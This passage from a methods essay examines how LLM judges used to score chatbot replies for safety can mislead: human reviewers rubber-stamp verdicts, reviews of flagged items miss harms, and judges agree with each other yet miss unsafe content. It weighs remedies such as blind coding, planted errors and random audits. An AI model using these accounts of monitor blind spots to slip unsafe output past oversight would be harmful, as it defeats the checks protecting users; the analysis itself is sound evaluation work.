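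Adding reviewers doesn't prevent deference either if they all see the judge's verdicts. Two reviewers who accept every verdict will agree perfectly, and the developer could mistake their agreement for a sign that the codebook is clear. In the New York experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% when they worked without seeing the suggestions to between 28% and 38% when they saw them.

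Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this uncritical approval the "rubber-stamp effect". They list it among 13 ways that using models to evaluate search engines can mislead. Another is using the judge to improve the system it will later score. In their analysis, reordering search results with an LLM judge improved them, according to human labels. But the same judge then gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1 after reordering, while human labels put those systems between 0.68 and 0.72. A developer would create the same problem by having a judge pick the safest of several draft replies and then reporting the share of chosen replies that the same judge labels unsafe.

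### How researchers defer to a judge

Researchers can also defer to a judge without reviewing any individual verdicts. They might run it once at temperature zero, calculate one agreement figure and publish a table with no gaps. These steps can look like validation even if the judge repeats the same errors on every run, the agreement comes mostly from easy items, or the program filled gaps in the table with default values.

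*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows that a single agreement figure can be very misleading. The study tested whether models could replace people in finding pairs that don't belong in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The models agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were bad, and the models found 9–20% of those, compared with 47% for a single person.

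Human checks are still needed when LLM judges agree with each other. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, and the two agreed on 96.3% of responses. Three people then independently labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Each judge agreed with the majority human label only about 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, a weakness the study could easily have missed if it had sampled only straightforward ones.

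A judge can rank systems correctly and still get individual verdicts wrong. Dietz and colleagues cite research on chatbots in which automatic scores ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but agreement on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure.

Many researchers who use judges report no human check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge, but only 16% compared a judge with human evaluation. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge, and 254 of them (37%) compared it with human evaluation. Another 179 had both kinds of evaluation but didn't compare them, though about three quarters of these measured at least one quality both ways.

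The survey didn't focus on safety, where checks may be more or less common. It also didn't record whether people had seen the judge's scores before giving their own, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of papers with a blind comparison.

The researchers used models to read the papers and had people code samples to check the models' work. On 90 papers, the model and the people agreed 89% of the time about whether a paper had compared a judge with human evaluation. But the people found an average of 14 results per paper and the model found only four, mainly because converting the files to text had lost most of the tables, so the researchers used the people's results for that part of the analysis. If they had only asked people to confirm the model's four results, they might never have noticed the other ten.

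In the emissions experiment, people with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than skeptics did. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favorably, could make the same mistake when they evaluate AI systems. This is plausible, but the participants weren't AI researchers, and other differences between enthusiasts and skeptics could explain the result.

### Why reviewing flagged items can't reveal missed harms

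A developer with little money for human review might ask people to read only the replies that the judge flagged. In the running example, they would read 78 replies. If they made no mistakes, they would remove the 38 false alarms and report an unsafe rate of 4.0%. That is below the true rate of 5.0% because the judge missed ten unsafe replies among the 922 that nobody read.

If the judge had missed 100 unsafe replies instead of ten, the reviewers would have seen the same 78 replies and reported the same 4.0%. Reviewing flagged replies can measure the judge's precision (40 out of 78, or 51%) but not its sensitivity, which requires knowing how many unsafe replies the judge passed. It also leaves the errors in the final rate less balanced, since reviewers correct false alarms but never misses. Clegg and colleagues make a similar point about models that summarize documents, where the only way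 to find omissions is to compare the summary with the original by hand.

Flags can also influence how people treat unflagged items. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) studied people correcting boxes that a model had drawn on images. People who saw marks on the boxes the model was unsure about edited the other boxes less often than people who saw no marks. This saves effort if the model's confidence is reliable, but a judge can be confidently wrong.

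Reviewing only the cases that an automated check flags can miss many failures. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a check failed 20 test cases from an AI application and passed 40, and two people rated all 60 without seeing its results. The published agreement figures imply that the first person found six failures among the cases the check had failed and six among those it had passed, while the second found two and four. A review of only the flagged cases would therefore have missed at least half of the failures that each person found. The check looked partly at structure and the people at content, so they weren't always looking for the same problems. But the developer would have learned of this difference only by having people rate cases that had passed.

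### Blind coding and its cost

The most dependable remedy is to have reviewers code replies before they see the judge's verdicts, so that they have nothing to defer to. The experiments by Schroeder and Choi directly support this, because people who worked alone agreed much less with the model. The main drawback is that the developer loses any time the suggestions would have saved, which was a lot for the policy experts but none for the crowd workers.

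The time needed also depends on what people have to read. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three people score 242 customer service conversations independently of two judges, with a fourth settling the cases where they disagreed strongly. Each person took about 24–36 minutes per conversation. At this pace, 200 conversations would take each person 80–120 hours, whereas 200 short replies would take under five hours at the pace of the doctors who rated chatbots' replies to simulated patients. For conversations about phone service, the human scores on two safety measures were three to six times as high as the judges', because people recorded far more safety events. The gap might have been smaller if people had seen the judges' scores first.

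A developer who also wants to use the judge's suggestions can save each person's label for a reply before showing them the judge's verdict, then let them revise the label. The developer can test the judge against the first labels and use the revised ones in the final results. None of these experiments tested this order, but it prevents the verdict from influencing the first label.

Reviewers who normally see the judge's verdicts could also code some replies blind at regular intervals. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, research on automated systems has shown that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Safety coding is a different task, so the effect may not carry over, but the blind labels would still be useful for checking the judge.

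### Planted errors, audits and disagreements

If reviewers have to see the verdicts, the developer can plant some wrong ones and count how many the reviewers correct. Suppose reviewers catch half of the planted misses (unsafe replies wrongly marked "safe") and also find five real ones. The judge probably missed about ten in total, provided the planted misses are as hard to spot as the real ones. This matters because reviewers who catch four fifths of the obvious errors may catch only a third of the subtle ones, as in the emissions experiment. The estimate is also rough when few errors are planted. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

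Planted errors measure deference but may not reduce it. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest, and this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help either, though it was only £0.75. Requiring participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject slightly fewer, including fewer wrong ones. A review form should therefore make accepting a verdict as much work as rejecting it, for example by asking for a one-line reason either way.

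Random audits of replies that the judge passed can find harms that a review of flagged replies misses. An audit of 200 of the 922 passed replies would have about a 9% chance of missing all ten unsafe ones. Mixing in flagged replies keeps the auditors from guessing the judge's verdicts.

Clegg and colleagues propose that humans review safety-critical items when the judges disagree, but this misses errors that all the judges share. Having another model do the review doesn't prevent deference, because earlier verdicts also influence LLM judges.

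The table compares these options for the 1,000 replies. The times are for one person working at the doctors' pace, and the number of disagreements comes from the earlier example with three judges.

| Review | Replies to read | Time | Can it reveal harms that the judge missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies only | 78 | 1.8 hours | No |
| Replies on which three judges disagree | 90 | 2.1 hours | Only if another judge flagged them |
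| Random audit of passed replies | 200 | 4.6 hours | Yes |
| Blind coding of flagged replies and a random sample of passed ones | 278 | 6.4 hours | Yes, and it also measures false alarms |
| Planted errors in an existing review | 30 extra | 0.7 hours extra | No, but it estimates how many errors reviewers overlook |

Blind coding of the mixed sample is worth doing when the replies are short, even though a second coder doubles the time. For long conversations, the developer may be able to collect only a few dozen blind labels. That is too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely, but enough to check whether reviewers who see the verdicts reach different conclusions from people who don't.
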